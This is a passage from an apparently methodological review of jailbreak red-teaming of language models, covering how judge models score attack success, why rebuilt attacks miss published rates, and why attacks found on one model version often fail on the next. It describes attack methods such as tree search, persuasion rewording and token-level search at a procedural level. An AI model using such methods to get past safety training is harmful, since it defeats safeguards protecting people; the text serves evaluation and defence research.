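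Agreement among judges is a stricter standard but doesn't establish that a success is real. Requiring it can only lower the measured success rate. If three judges each independently missed 10% of real successes, they would unanimously confirm only 73% of them. *MT-JailBench* had no human labels to show which rate was closer to the truth. The judges may also share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous about some kinds of request and still disagreed with the human labels. When three of the four judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was much less accurate than usual.

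### Validating a judge and reporting it

Published validations differ widely on how reliable judges are. *DoubtProbe* (2026) had three experts label 50 replies from each type of attack and found that GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 98.3% of the time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels better than three other judges did, whether or not the target model had defences. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge correctly classified 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

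Much of this contrast probably comes from which replies people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its finding that judges do little better than chance applies to those difficult cases, not to all of a model's replies. A sample made up mostly of refusals can instead make a poor judge look accurate. If 95 of 100 replies are refusals, a judge that always answers "failure" is 95% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports beside accuracy, corrects for the agreement expected by chance and gives this judge a score of 0.

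The sample also has to be large enough for the number of attempts. Fifty failed replies with no false successes are still consistent with an FPR of about 6%. Showing that a judge wrongly passes fewer than one failed reply in 2,000 takes about 6,000 labelled failures without a mistake. For best-of-100 results, it usually takes less work to have people check the apparent successes, because there are far fewer of them. This finds the false successes but not the real ones that the judge missed, so the tester also needs to check a random sample of the replies the judge rejected.

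The most important thing to document is the definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between a reply that doesn't refuse, one that breaks a policy, one that gives useful help towards a prohibited goal, and a task that the model demonstrably completed. The right definition depends on the harm. An abusive message is harmful as text, whereas instructions have to be correct to be dangerous. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail, so their labels can't validate a judge meant to measure useful help.

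The report should identify the judge by exact model version and include its full instructions, its sampling settings, the threshold for success and the rule for choosing among several replies. The threshold alone isn't enough to reproduce the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier description of their study had left out the step that converts the 1-to-5 ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who followed that description and averaged the raw ratings would count every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, because the lowest possible average is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend scoring the same saved replies more than once to see how often the judge's verdicts change.

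Reports should compare the judge with human labels separately for each combination of target model and attack type, giving true and false positive rates and the number of labels. The labellers shouldn't know which model or attack produced a reply. With two models and five attack types, 100 labels per combination comes to 1,000 labels. A team that can't collect that many can still save every reply, including those its judge marked as failed attacks, so that others can later apply a better judge to both old and new results.

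## Can another team rebuild an attack from its published description?

Saved replies let other teams rescore an old search, but a team that wants to run the attack on a new model needs the attack itself. Suppose the hotel tester writes in a paper that an attacker model rewrites the request after each refusal, for up to ten attempts. Many different programs fit that description, because it leaves out the attacker model's instructions and doesn't specify whether the attacker sees every earlier refusal or only the latest, or whether an attempt that ends in a connection error counts toward the ten. If a second team gets 25% where the tester reported 40%, it can't tell whether it built the wrong program or the tester published the wrong number.

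Studies that re-implement attacks don't always test whether the published descriptions are enough to rebuild them. Nguyen and colleagues adapted their eight attacks to the models and hardware they had, and say their results are not meant to reproduce the original scores.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

*Jailbreak Foundry* set out to match published scores by using AI agents to turn papers into working attack programs. One agent reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, and another writes the program. Without running the program, an auditor agent then compares it with the plan line by line and sends back a list of deviations. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

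The team tested each rebuilt attack with the same harmful requests, target model and parameters as its paper, and the same judge where feasible. It tested one set-up per paper, usually the one behind the main result on the paper's most recent GPT model. The agents could read official code for 22 of the 30 attacks and rebuilt the other 8 from the paper alone. The gap is the rebuilt attack's success rate minus the published one, in percentage points.

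| | Attacks | Mean gap | Mean gap, ignoring direction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official code available | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 | −16.0 to +20.0 |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 | −11.8 to +2.0 |
| All | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 | −16.0 to +20.0 |

These figures come from the published and rebuilt rates. *Jailbreak Foundry* itself reports a mean absolute gap of 5.7, but three of its printed gaps don't match the rates beside them.

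If a search has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 50 goals, the success rates of two runs of the same program will differ by about six percentage points on average, by chance alone. A five-point gap is therefore little evidence that an agent misread a paper, though gaps of 16 or 20 points are harder to explain by chance.

The mean difference of +0.26 overstates how closely the rebuilt attacks match the published ones, because attacks that beat their published rates cancel out those that fell short. Four rebuilt attacks beat their published rates by more than 13 points. The team attributes the largest increase, from 68% to 88%, partly to stronger retries, which reduced invalid replies. That rebuilt attack is stronger than the one in the paper, so it is not a faithful copy.

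The procedure also revised rebuilt attacks that fell more than 10 points short, but not those that came out 10 points too high. A more capable agent looked for the cause of the shortfall, changed the program and ran it again, and the team kept the new version if its rate was at least as high as before. Some of the improvement would have appeared without any change to the code, because attacks that fall far short have often been partly unlucky and tend to do better on a second run.

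Six attacks went through this repair, which reduced their mean shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would be about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. The one-sided repair therefore makes the result look better, but only by a point or two.

A more serious limitation is that the published number used as the target may itself be wrong. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. A team that rebuilt this attack and reused a judge that accepts such replies might well get 43% again and conclude that the reproduction had succeeded. *Jailbreak Foundry* deliberately reused the original judges where it could, so any errors those judges made would carry over.

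Many of the published rates were also so high that a flawed rebuild could come close to matching them. Half were 92% or higher, mostly on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The team acknowledges that a single setting can be uninformative when nearly every request succeeds, since a careless copy of a strong attack may also score above 90%.

### What official code adds

To measure the value of official code, the team rebuilt five of the attacks both with and without it. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The benefit ranged from about 5 percentage points for simple attacks to almost 49 for a multi-turn attack, which met every goal when the agents could read its code and only about half without it. According to the team, the code mostly supplied small choices that the papers had left out, such as default settings, longer background text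 and strict output formats, and added no new mechanism.

Some of the five attacks were among those that most exceeded their published rates, so the averages probably overstate the benefit. The attacks rebuilt with code averaged nine points above their published rates, so having the code doesn't guarantee reproducing the published number.

The result also depends on which model plans the rebuild. The team replaced the model behind the planning agent, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 and rebuilt three attacks. The multi-turn attack fell from 100% to 46%, and an attack of medium complexity fell from 72% to 54%. A simple attack with no official code rose from 79% to 82%. The multi-turn attack reached 94% with no planner at all, so the weaker planner was worse than none. The team tried each combination only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of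 54 points. A team that had started with Kimi K2.5 could easily have concluded that the published 100% was false.

A rebuilt attack can match the official code closely and still miss the published success rate. The team compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code on eight criteria, including prompts, control flow and search budget, and scored them between 12 and 16 out of 16. The attack that scored 12 came within five percentage points of its published rate, while one that scored 15 fell 9.5 percentage points short. For the attack with the largest gap, 16 percentage points, the repair agent found that the main logic already matched the original. The team suspects that message formatting, limits on reply length or the provider's own behaviour caused the difference.

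### Errors in shared code

Teams that use existing software inherit its mistakes. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox of twelve attacks. Its developers looked for such mistakes in existing tools and corrected them. The mistakes were mostly in the code between the attack and the model, which papers seldom describe.

Some attack programs search directly over tokens and can produce attacks that no user could type. Suppose such a program tests the token "note" at the end of a request followed by the token "book" at the start of the attack string. Someone who types the same text may send the single token "notebook", so the model receives a different input. The older tools checked only the attack string and missed merges at its edges. Checking the whole conversation rejected about 2% more candidates, but this affected 94% of 3,000 attack runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that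 passed the old check were impossible to type. An attack that relies on such a candidate works in the laboratory but fails against any service that accepts only text.

A second kind of error involves the chat template, the hidden text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers train a model with one template, but some public software supplied a different one or left out the marker that ends a turn. The model then receives a conversation in a format that was not used in its safety training. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same program sends a different input the next day.

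Another error arises when software processes prompts of different lengths in one batch, which should give almost the same replies as processing each prompt separately. With a widely used library function, Llama 3.1 8B's batched replies matched the separate ones for an average of 7.5 tokens before diverging. With the toolbox's replacement function, they matched for about 53. The developers say the differences were much larger than rounding would explain. Their replacement did slightly worse than the original function on one of the six models they tested.

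Together, the corrections to tokenization raised the success rate of a gradient-based attack by up to 28% over an existing implementation with the same weights, requests and algorithm. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, or how much each correction contributed. The result may not apply to attacks on commercial models, because it comes from an old 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and the toolbox mainly covers attacks that need access to a model's internals. Still, the result shows that a tool can make an attack look weaker than it is, even though strings that nobody could type make it look stronger.

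*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory) to the settings that papers often fail to report clearly. It argues that researchers spend considerable effort reconstructing such details before they can make a fair comparison.

### Published rates that MLCommons could not reproduce

Benchmark builders run into these problems whenever they adopt someone else's attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models with twelve attacks collected from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they could not always reproduce the published success rates.

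A rebuilt attack may not match its published results for several reasons. Papers define success differently and use different judges. Some attacks are several years old, and newer models may resist them better. Attacks tuned on one model family don't always work on others.

These explanations are plausible, but Maple and colleagues didn't test them, for example by running an attack on its original model with its original judge. They also withhold the attacks' identities for safety, so they don't say which attacks failed to match or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how much of any shortfall came from newer models, the judge, or mistakes in the new code. MLCommons keeps the code and records for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed the implementations.

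The method for choosing settings also makes a match less likely. The team listed the variants in each attack's documentation and tried a range of them on about 15 harmful requests and three models. It kept the variants with the highest success rates, as judged by people and models, whether or not the original paper had used them. The 15 or so requests did not appear in the final benchmark, so the selection doesn't inflate the final rates the way reporting the best of a hundred prompts does. But the sample was small. If each variant received one reply per request and model, it was judged on about 45 replies. A variant with a true success rate of 30% would then routinely score anywhere from 23% to 37%, so the team may often have picked variants that scored highest by chance.

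Maple and colleagues also don't test the attacks on any model that helped build them. If the hotel tester tuned prompts on assistant A and then used them to compare A with assistant B, A would look worse than it is because the prompts were made to fit its weaknesses.

The benchmark missed one overlap between the models used to write attacks and the models it tested. Qwen2.5-7B had helped write the prompts for one attack, and the same checkpoint was tested under a slightly different name. The team noticed only after collecting the replies, and kept both the model and the attack. It calculates that dropping this attack, one of eleven in the results, would lower the model's unsafe-response rate by at most a tenth of its distance from 100%, or six points for a model with a rate of 40%. That limit doesn't account for the same model also being one of the three used to choose settings for all the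 other attacks. The next version will compare checkpoints instead of names.

### Sorting the causes

The table lists the causes with an example of each and the material that would help another team to identify it.

| Cause of the mismatch | Example | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | A multi-turn attack met about half its goals when rebuilt without code, and all of them with it | Official code and the configuration of the reported run |
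| Code errors | Wrong templates and impossible token sequences | The exact tokens the model received |
| Changed or retired models | Two of the ten models MLCommons selected dropped out when their host changed its offering | A saved copy of the weights, which only open-weight models allow |
| Different success criteria | The Scots Gaelic replies | Saved replies, scored again by one judge |
| Mistakes in rebuilding | A weaker planning agent cut a rate from 100% to 46% | The original program, run beside the new one |
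| Chance | Two runs of one program with 50 goals | Repeated runs |

Published code helps only if it runs, and research on software engineering suggests that it often doesn't. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 studies that used language models. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. None of the five could be fully reproduced, though two seemed partly reproducible. The obstacles included missing or incomplete code, unstated model versions, and models that OpenAI had since retired. Failure rates may differ for attack papers, but those papers depend on the same commercial models.

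Readers can answer most questions about the procedure from code that runs. It shows the attacker's instructions, the default settings, the order of the steps and the rule for retries. In the hotel example, it would show whether a connection error counts as an attempt. It doesn't show whether the public settings produced the published number, or how many other settings the authors tried first. Nor does it show which checkpoint a provider was serving during the experiment, or whether the judge was right. If the code has a template error, everyone who runs it repeats the error and may get the same wrong rate.

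If a rebuilt attack falls short of the published result, the team can learn more by also running the original code on the same day, against the same target and with the same judge. Suppose the hotel paper reported 40%, the original code now gets 28%, and the rebuilt attack gets 25%. The rebuilding then accounts for at most 3 points of the 15-point shortfall, and the other 12 come from a change in the target or judge, a difference in settings, or chance. *Jailbreak Foundry* made this comparison for one attack on three requests, and both programs succeeded on the same two and failed on the third. Its main results compare rebuilt attacks only with published numbers, so a match could hide two errors that cancel out, such as a weaker program and a more lenient judge.

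## Why do attacks found on one model version often fail on the next?

Even a team with the original program and every saved attack faces a changing target, because developers replace their models every few months. Suppose the hotel chain upgrades its booking assistant, the tester resends the three messages that once got the discount code, and the new assistant declines. The chain can't conclude from this that it has fixed the problem, because those messages might also fail on many other assistants, including less secure ones.

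### Four generations of Gemma

The most direct measurements come from *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), which tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Mitra's search program kept a grid of attacks, in which each cell held the highest-scoring attack found so far for one combination of attack strategy, text encoding and harm category. The program made new attacks by altering and combining stored ones, 50 at a time for 200 rounds, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the replies. Mitra ran three searches per model, each with a different seed. Each search produced an archive of up to 288 attacks tuned to that model, which Mitra then replayed on the other three models.

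Depending on the model, between 12.3% and 33.7% of the archived attacks succeeded on the model they were tuned to, compared with 1.4% to 7.9% on the other generations. Transfer was low both from older models to newer ones and from newer to older.

| Model | Harmful successes after a search (%) | Replies after a search that weren't refusals (%) | Harmful successes for plain requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
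| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 19.0 | 45.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3 | 33.9 | 4.6 |

The first version of the paper reported much more transfer because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, replayed attacks succeeded 49–52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. The November 2026 revision also requires the judge to label the reply harmful. According to Mitra, the old criterion overstated success by a factor of 2 to 3 on the home model and 6 to 16 in transfer.

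The two factors probably differ because the search rewards harmful replies only on the model it runs against. After a search on Gemma 3, about half of the unrefused replies were harmful. When attacks found on other generations got past Gemma 3's refusals, only about 10 to 15% of the replies were harmful.

The revision also withdraws two p-values of about 0.03, which a permutation test on three runs per model can't produce. Because of rounding, the program treated some re-orderings of the real results as having a smaller difference than the real one, so it didn't count them.

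Attacks on Gemma 2 succeeded 9.7% of the time in one run and 30.6% in another, while Gemma 3's three runs all fell between 32.9% and 35.2%. With one run per model, Mitra might have reported that the two were almost equally vulnerable, or that Gemma 3 was more than three times as vulnerable. Success rates within single attack categories varied even more. On Gemma 4, 69.4% of the copyright attacks succeeded in one run and 2.8% in each of the other two. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, so the order of those models is fairly credible, but the size of the differences is not well established.

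The judge's labels are another weakness. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked 46 replies that the smaller judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34, including only 5 of the 10 in the copyright category. Each generation is also larger than the last, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the generations differ in more than age.

Mitra's transfer rates are shares of the whole archive, including attacks that never worked on the model they were found on. About 34% of the Gemma 3 attacks worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. But only 12.3% of the Gemma 4 attacks worked on Gemma 4, and at least 4.7% worked on Gemma 1. If all the attacks that worked on Gemma 1 also worked on Gemma 4, more than a third of the successful Gemma 4 attacks transferred. Mitra doesn't report how many attacks worked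 on both models, so his conclusion that harmful successes rarely transfer is firmer for some pairs of models than for others.

The home rates also come at the end of a search of 10,000 attempts, while a replay gives each attack one chance, which explains part of the gap. The plain-request rates in the last column of the table are a better reference point for the replays. The replayed attacks succeeded 4.5–6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, where plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time, and 1.4–2.8% of the time on Gemma 4, where plain requests succeeded 4.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the archives and the plain requests contain the harm categories in different proportions. Still, it suggests that most of what the search learned about one generation was useless against the others, and may even have been a handicap.

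### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than its predecessor, and the same has happened among commercial models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. He ran complete attacks against each model and did not replay any. Two types of attack covered all three models. One was a tree search like the one described earlier. The other was a persuasion attack, in which the attacker model rewords the request once, without feedback, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

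| Percentage of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

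The success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled with Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from returning nothing on 44% of attempts. When it replied, tree search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Missing replies don't explain the persuasion result, because the gap between the models is just as wide among the attempts that got a reply.

Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the weakest model depends on how many of the five judges have to agree. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if at least three must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust at every setting.

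The attacker model also changed. Franco attacked the first two models with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Some months later, he attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer, 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model. He argues that a stronger attacker should raise success rates by a similar amount for every type of attack, but the rise was sixteenfold for persuasion and small for tree search. That argument is not very strong, because a persuasion attack gets one chance and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can recover from a poor first prompt. Franco also cites the fall in child-safety failures under tree search, since a better attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. He concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. He notes that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

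### An impression from one attack program

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in their paper on the evolutionary attack program *REPRO*, report something that seems to contradict the Gemma results. They observed that attacks found on earlier versions of a model family, such as Grok, often worked on later versions "with minimal adaptation", though they say they didn't measure how often.

Their program adapts old attacks. Up to 8 of the 24 attempts in each starting set come from earlier successes, and the search continues until its judge accepts a reply or the program stops without a success. An old attack that fails unchanged can therefore still lead to a success after a few revisions, which is compatible with Mitra's finding that unchanged attacks mostly fail. The order of testing is also part of the set-up, because a model tested later is tested with a larger stock of old successes.

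### Fitting to one checkpoint

An old attack can fail on a new version because it exploited a quirk of the old checkpoint, because the developer trained the new model against it, or because something around the model changed, such as a filter. The first explanation has the best evidence.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then use a shorter post-training stage to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would have the same weaknesses if its developer repeated the whole process with the same data. A company can hardly afford to test this on a large model, so they used an existing collection of models with one billion parameters. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways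 of choosing and filtering the pretraining text. Each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in the seed, which sets the model's initial random weights and the order of the data.

The team gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which made 150 models. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model, sampled 20 replies to each prompt, and recorded the share that weren't refusals. The correlation between two models' 3,212 rates is close to 1 if the prompts that often work on one also often work on the other.

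With only 20 replies per prompt, chance would keep the measured correlation between even two identical models below 1. To correct for this, the team divided the correlation between two models by the correlation between repeated measurements of the same model. For example, if repeated measurements of each model correlate at 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.73 between two models becomes 0.73 / 0.9, or about 0.81.

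| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that work at least 9 times in 10 on one model and also do so on the other | Leads of 10–20 points between attack templates that reverse on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a new post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, with a new pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

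Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes. A similar-sized gap between the first two rows also appeared in smaller models and, for the one recipe on which the team tried it, with different safety-training data.

The pretraining run has a large effect on how attacks rank. The prompts included 91 attack templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its partner in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in different runs. Chance explains part of the disagreement, because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. But the same noise affects pairs that share a run, and they agreed more than twice as often.

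The pattern of weaknesses is specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Given the rates for one model, Chang and colleagues could always pick out the other model from the same run among all 75 runs. With fifty randomly chosen prompts, they could do so 98% of the time.

Any two models should agree somewhat, because some templates are strong and some requests are easy whichever model receives them. For the template prompts, the team estimated both effects for each model and subtracted them, leaving how well each template suited each request. After this subtraction, the difference between the correlations for shared and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the part of the results specific to one run is mostly how well particular templates suit particular requests.

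### Repeating the seed does not repeat the weaknesses

Retraining a lost model from the same seed may not recreate its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more on their own hardware, with identical starting weights and data order. The copies and the original correlated at 0.844 on average. For that data recipe, runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models sharing one run at 0.985, so repeating the seed recovered very little of the lost similarity. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

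Attacks found on one model version often fail on the next because graphics processors vary slightly in how they carry out calculations, as with the rounding differences that change replies at temperature 0. These variations accumulate over a training run, so the finished models refuse different prompts. A record of the training data, code and seed therefore can't replace a saved copy of the weights for checking an old result.

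### Why strong prompts still carried over

In the same study, however, the most effective prompts transferred well between models. For each model, the team took the 322 prompts that worked best, a tenth of the total. These worked 93% as often on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data. To keep lucky successes from inflating the results, the team chose the prompts using half of the replies and measured their success rate on the other half.

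The two findings are compatible because a ranking can change when the success rates barely move. Suppose one template works on 90% of attempts and another on 88%. If a new pretraining run shifts each rate by two or three points, the second template may overtake the first, but an attacker who had kept using either one would hardly notice.

These models were also easy to break. An automatic judge classified an average of 53% of replies to the jailbreak prompts as non-refusals. The judge often missed refusals, and correcting for this with human labels lowered the figure to 28%. Even so, many prompts worked on nearly all the models. On a model that resists almost every attack, the few that work may depend much more on its quirks, but the researchers didn't test that.

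The study by Chang and colleagues is more useful for explaining why attacks fail to transfer than for predicting whether they will transfer between commercial releases. Its largest models had one billion parameters, and it counted non-refusals as successes. In the Gemma study, non-refusals transferred far more widely than harmful replies did. To check the judge, the team labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves. The difference between shared and separate runs remained, though it was somewhat smaller by their labels (0.156) than by the judge's (0.203).

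Real updates also change more than the order of training examples. If a developer keeps the pretrained model and only adds post-training, these results suggest that many old attacks will carry over, unless the new post-training targets them. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this, reporting that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from their pretrained models. If the developer pretrains a new model, many of its finer details will change even if the data and methods don't. Outsiders usually don't know which happened, even when a name such as Fable 5.1 suggests a small update.

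Chance differences between training runs affect how often a model breaks, as well as where. The data recipe accounted for about half of the variation in overall attack success rate (ASR), the pretraining run for a third and the post-training seed for the rest. Comparing two data recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the order from all six models per recipe. If a developer changes the data, retrains once and sees a lower ASR, the drop may therefore be due to chance.

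### When attacks transfer

Some attacks do carry over. To look for what predicts this, Angell and colleagues compared every pair of models, using the 20 open-weight models and 10,329 prompts described earlier. The prompts combine 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, and nobody had tuned them to either model in a pair.

One predictor was a prompt's strength on the source model, measured by its mean score there. The other was how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. To measure this, the team ran 10,000 harmless instructions through both models and recorded each model's activations near the end of its processing. Within each model, they linked every instruction to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one.

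Attacks always transferred strongly between highly similar models, but transfer between models with low similarity varied. The relationship between similarity and transfer was noticeably tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could arise because similar models also have similar safety training. To test for a causal link, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another, using only the other's answers to harmless instructions. The two models became more similar internally, in one case going from 0.28 to 0.42 on the measure above, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that at least part of transfer comes from how models represent text in general, though the experiment covered three pairs of models.

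This suggests that old attacks should transfer best when the two versions have similar representations, for instance because the developer trained the new version on the old one's output. But the study pools successive versions of a family with unrelated models, so it doesn't show how much transfer to expect from one release to the next.

### Targeted fixes

Developers can also train a new model on the attacks that testers found in the old one. Those attacks would then fail because of this deliberate change, rather than chance in training.

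Outsiders have little direct evidence of targeted fixes because developers seldom say what they trained on. Fable 5.1 may be an example. Under tree search, failures on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5%, which Franco takes as a sign that targeted repair works. But under persuasion, failures on the same requests rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. His counts for both attacks add up to 77 confirmed failures for Fable 5 and 75 for Fable 5.1. If the developer did make a repair, it reduced failures under tree search but left the total almost unchanged. The fall under tree search might also have come from a general change in training, or partly from the change of attacker.

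The Gemma results show a similar imbalance. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4, while the rate for misinformation attacks fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%. Gemma 4's training seems to have targeted particular categories, but Mitra had no access to the training details and can't confirm this.

Testers can check for a targeted fix by withholding some attacks. Suppose a search on the old assistant yields 40 working attacks, and the tester gives the chain a random 20. If the new assistant resists those 20 but falls for most of the others, the chain has patched those attacks and little else. If it resists both sets equally well, the assistant may have improved generally, or the attacks may have fitted only the old checkpoint. The tester needs a fresh search on the new assistant to tell which.

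### Changes around the model

Old attacks may fail even if the model's weights have not changed, because the deployer could have filtered the replies, lowered the temperature, or rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied only the system prompt to give the model different personalities, and the model's resistance to jailbreaks changed with them. Test results under one system prompt may therefore not hold for a customer who writes a different one.

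From outside, changes to a model's safeguards look much the same as changes to the model itself. When Fable 5 returned an empty reply, Franco treated it as the model declining to engage, but a filter in front of the model could also have produced it. The difference matters to anyone who uses the model without the filter. Testers can run attacks on an open-weight model with and without each safeguard. With a commercial model, they depend on the developer to tell them what changed or give them access to the model without safeguards.

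### Why the studies seem to disagree

Mitra's results suggest that attacks rarely transfer, while Angell and colleagues' results suggest that strong attacks often do. Chang and colleagues find both large differences and strong agreement. The studies use "transfer" for different quantities.

| Study | Where the attacks come from | What counts as success | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
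| Mitra | A search on one model | A harmful reply | Share of the saved attacks that succeed on another model |
| Chang and colleagues | Public jailbreak prompts | Any reply that isn't a refusal | Agreement between two models' rates, prompt by prompt |
| Angell and colleagues | Public jailbreak strategies | At least one of ten replies that scores 0.5 or more with the judge | How well strength on one model predicts success on another |
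| Alotaibi and Ahmed | A search on earlier versions, followed by more searching | Acceptance by the judge that guides the search | Nothing systematic |

Whether an attack transfers probably depends most on where it came from. A search on one model selects whatever works there, including attacks that exploit quirks no other model has. Public jailbreaks became public because they worked for many people on several models, so they have already been selected for transfer.

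Results also depend on whether a study measures how many attacks transfer or how well it can predict which ones will. Suppose 1,000 prompts are tried on two models, and 100 work on model A but only five of those, and no others, work on model B. Just 5% of A's attacks have transferred. But the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on B did better on A than a randomly chosen one that fails on B, counting ties as half, is 95%. Angell and colleagues used a measure of this kind (the area under the ROC curve), so their strong results are compatible with very low transfer rates.

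A lenient success criterion also raises measured transfer. Angell and colleagues found in their experiments that weak judges often count non-refusals as successes and considerably overstate transfer. Mitra's two versions show how large the effect can be when nothing else changes.

### What replay and fresh search each show about a new version

In the Gemma study, attacks tuned to Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model but at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A tester who had only those attacks would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer. But fresh searches on Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, making it the most vulnerable of the four generations. Both kinds of test found lower success rates on Gemma 4, but the size of the drop differed. The success rate of attacks tuned to Gemma 3 fell from 33.7% to 2.4% on Gemma 4, while fresh searches succeeded 12.3% of the time.

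Testers should expect replayed attacks to succeed less often after almost any change of model. The attacks were archived because they worked well on the old version, which biases the comparison against it. For the same reason, MLCommons doesn't use attacks to test the models that helped build them. The bias also appears when attacks are replayed on older models. Gemma 4 is the most resistant generation, yet attacks tuned to it succeeded at most 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1 and at most 6.7% on Gemma 3.

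The hotel tester could run all these tests at once by searching both assistants with the same program and budget and replaying each set of attacks on both. The results might look like this:

| Test | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attacks saved from the old assistant | 30 work | 4 work |
| 40 attacks saved from the new assistant | 5 work | 31 work |
| Fresh search for 50 secrets | 20 found | 19 found |

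The old attacks succeed far less often on the new assistant, but the new attacks do just as badly on the old one, and fresh searches find almost the same number of secrets on each. The assistants are about equally secure against this tester but fail on different inputs. If the fresh search had found only five secrets on the new assistant, the chain would have evidence of a real improvement, provided the search was repeated the usual number of times.

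The table also shows that only 30 of the 40 old attacks still work on the old assistant, because some were archived after succeeding by luck. The fair comparison is therefore between 30 successes on the old assistant and 4 on the new one. A tester who doesn't rerun the attacks on the old assistant will wrongly attribute ten failures to the new version.

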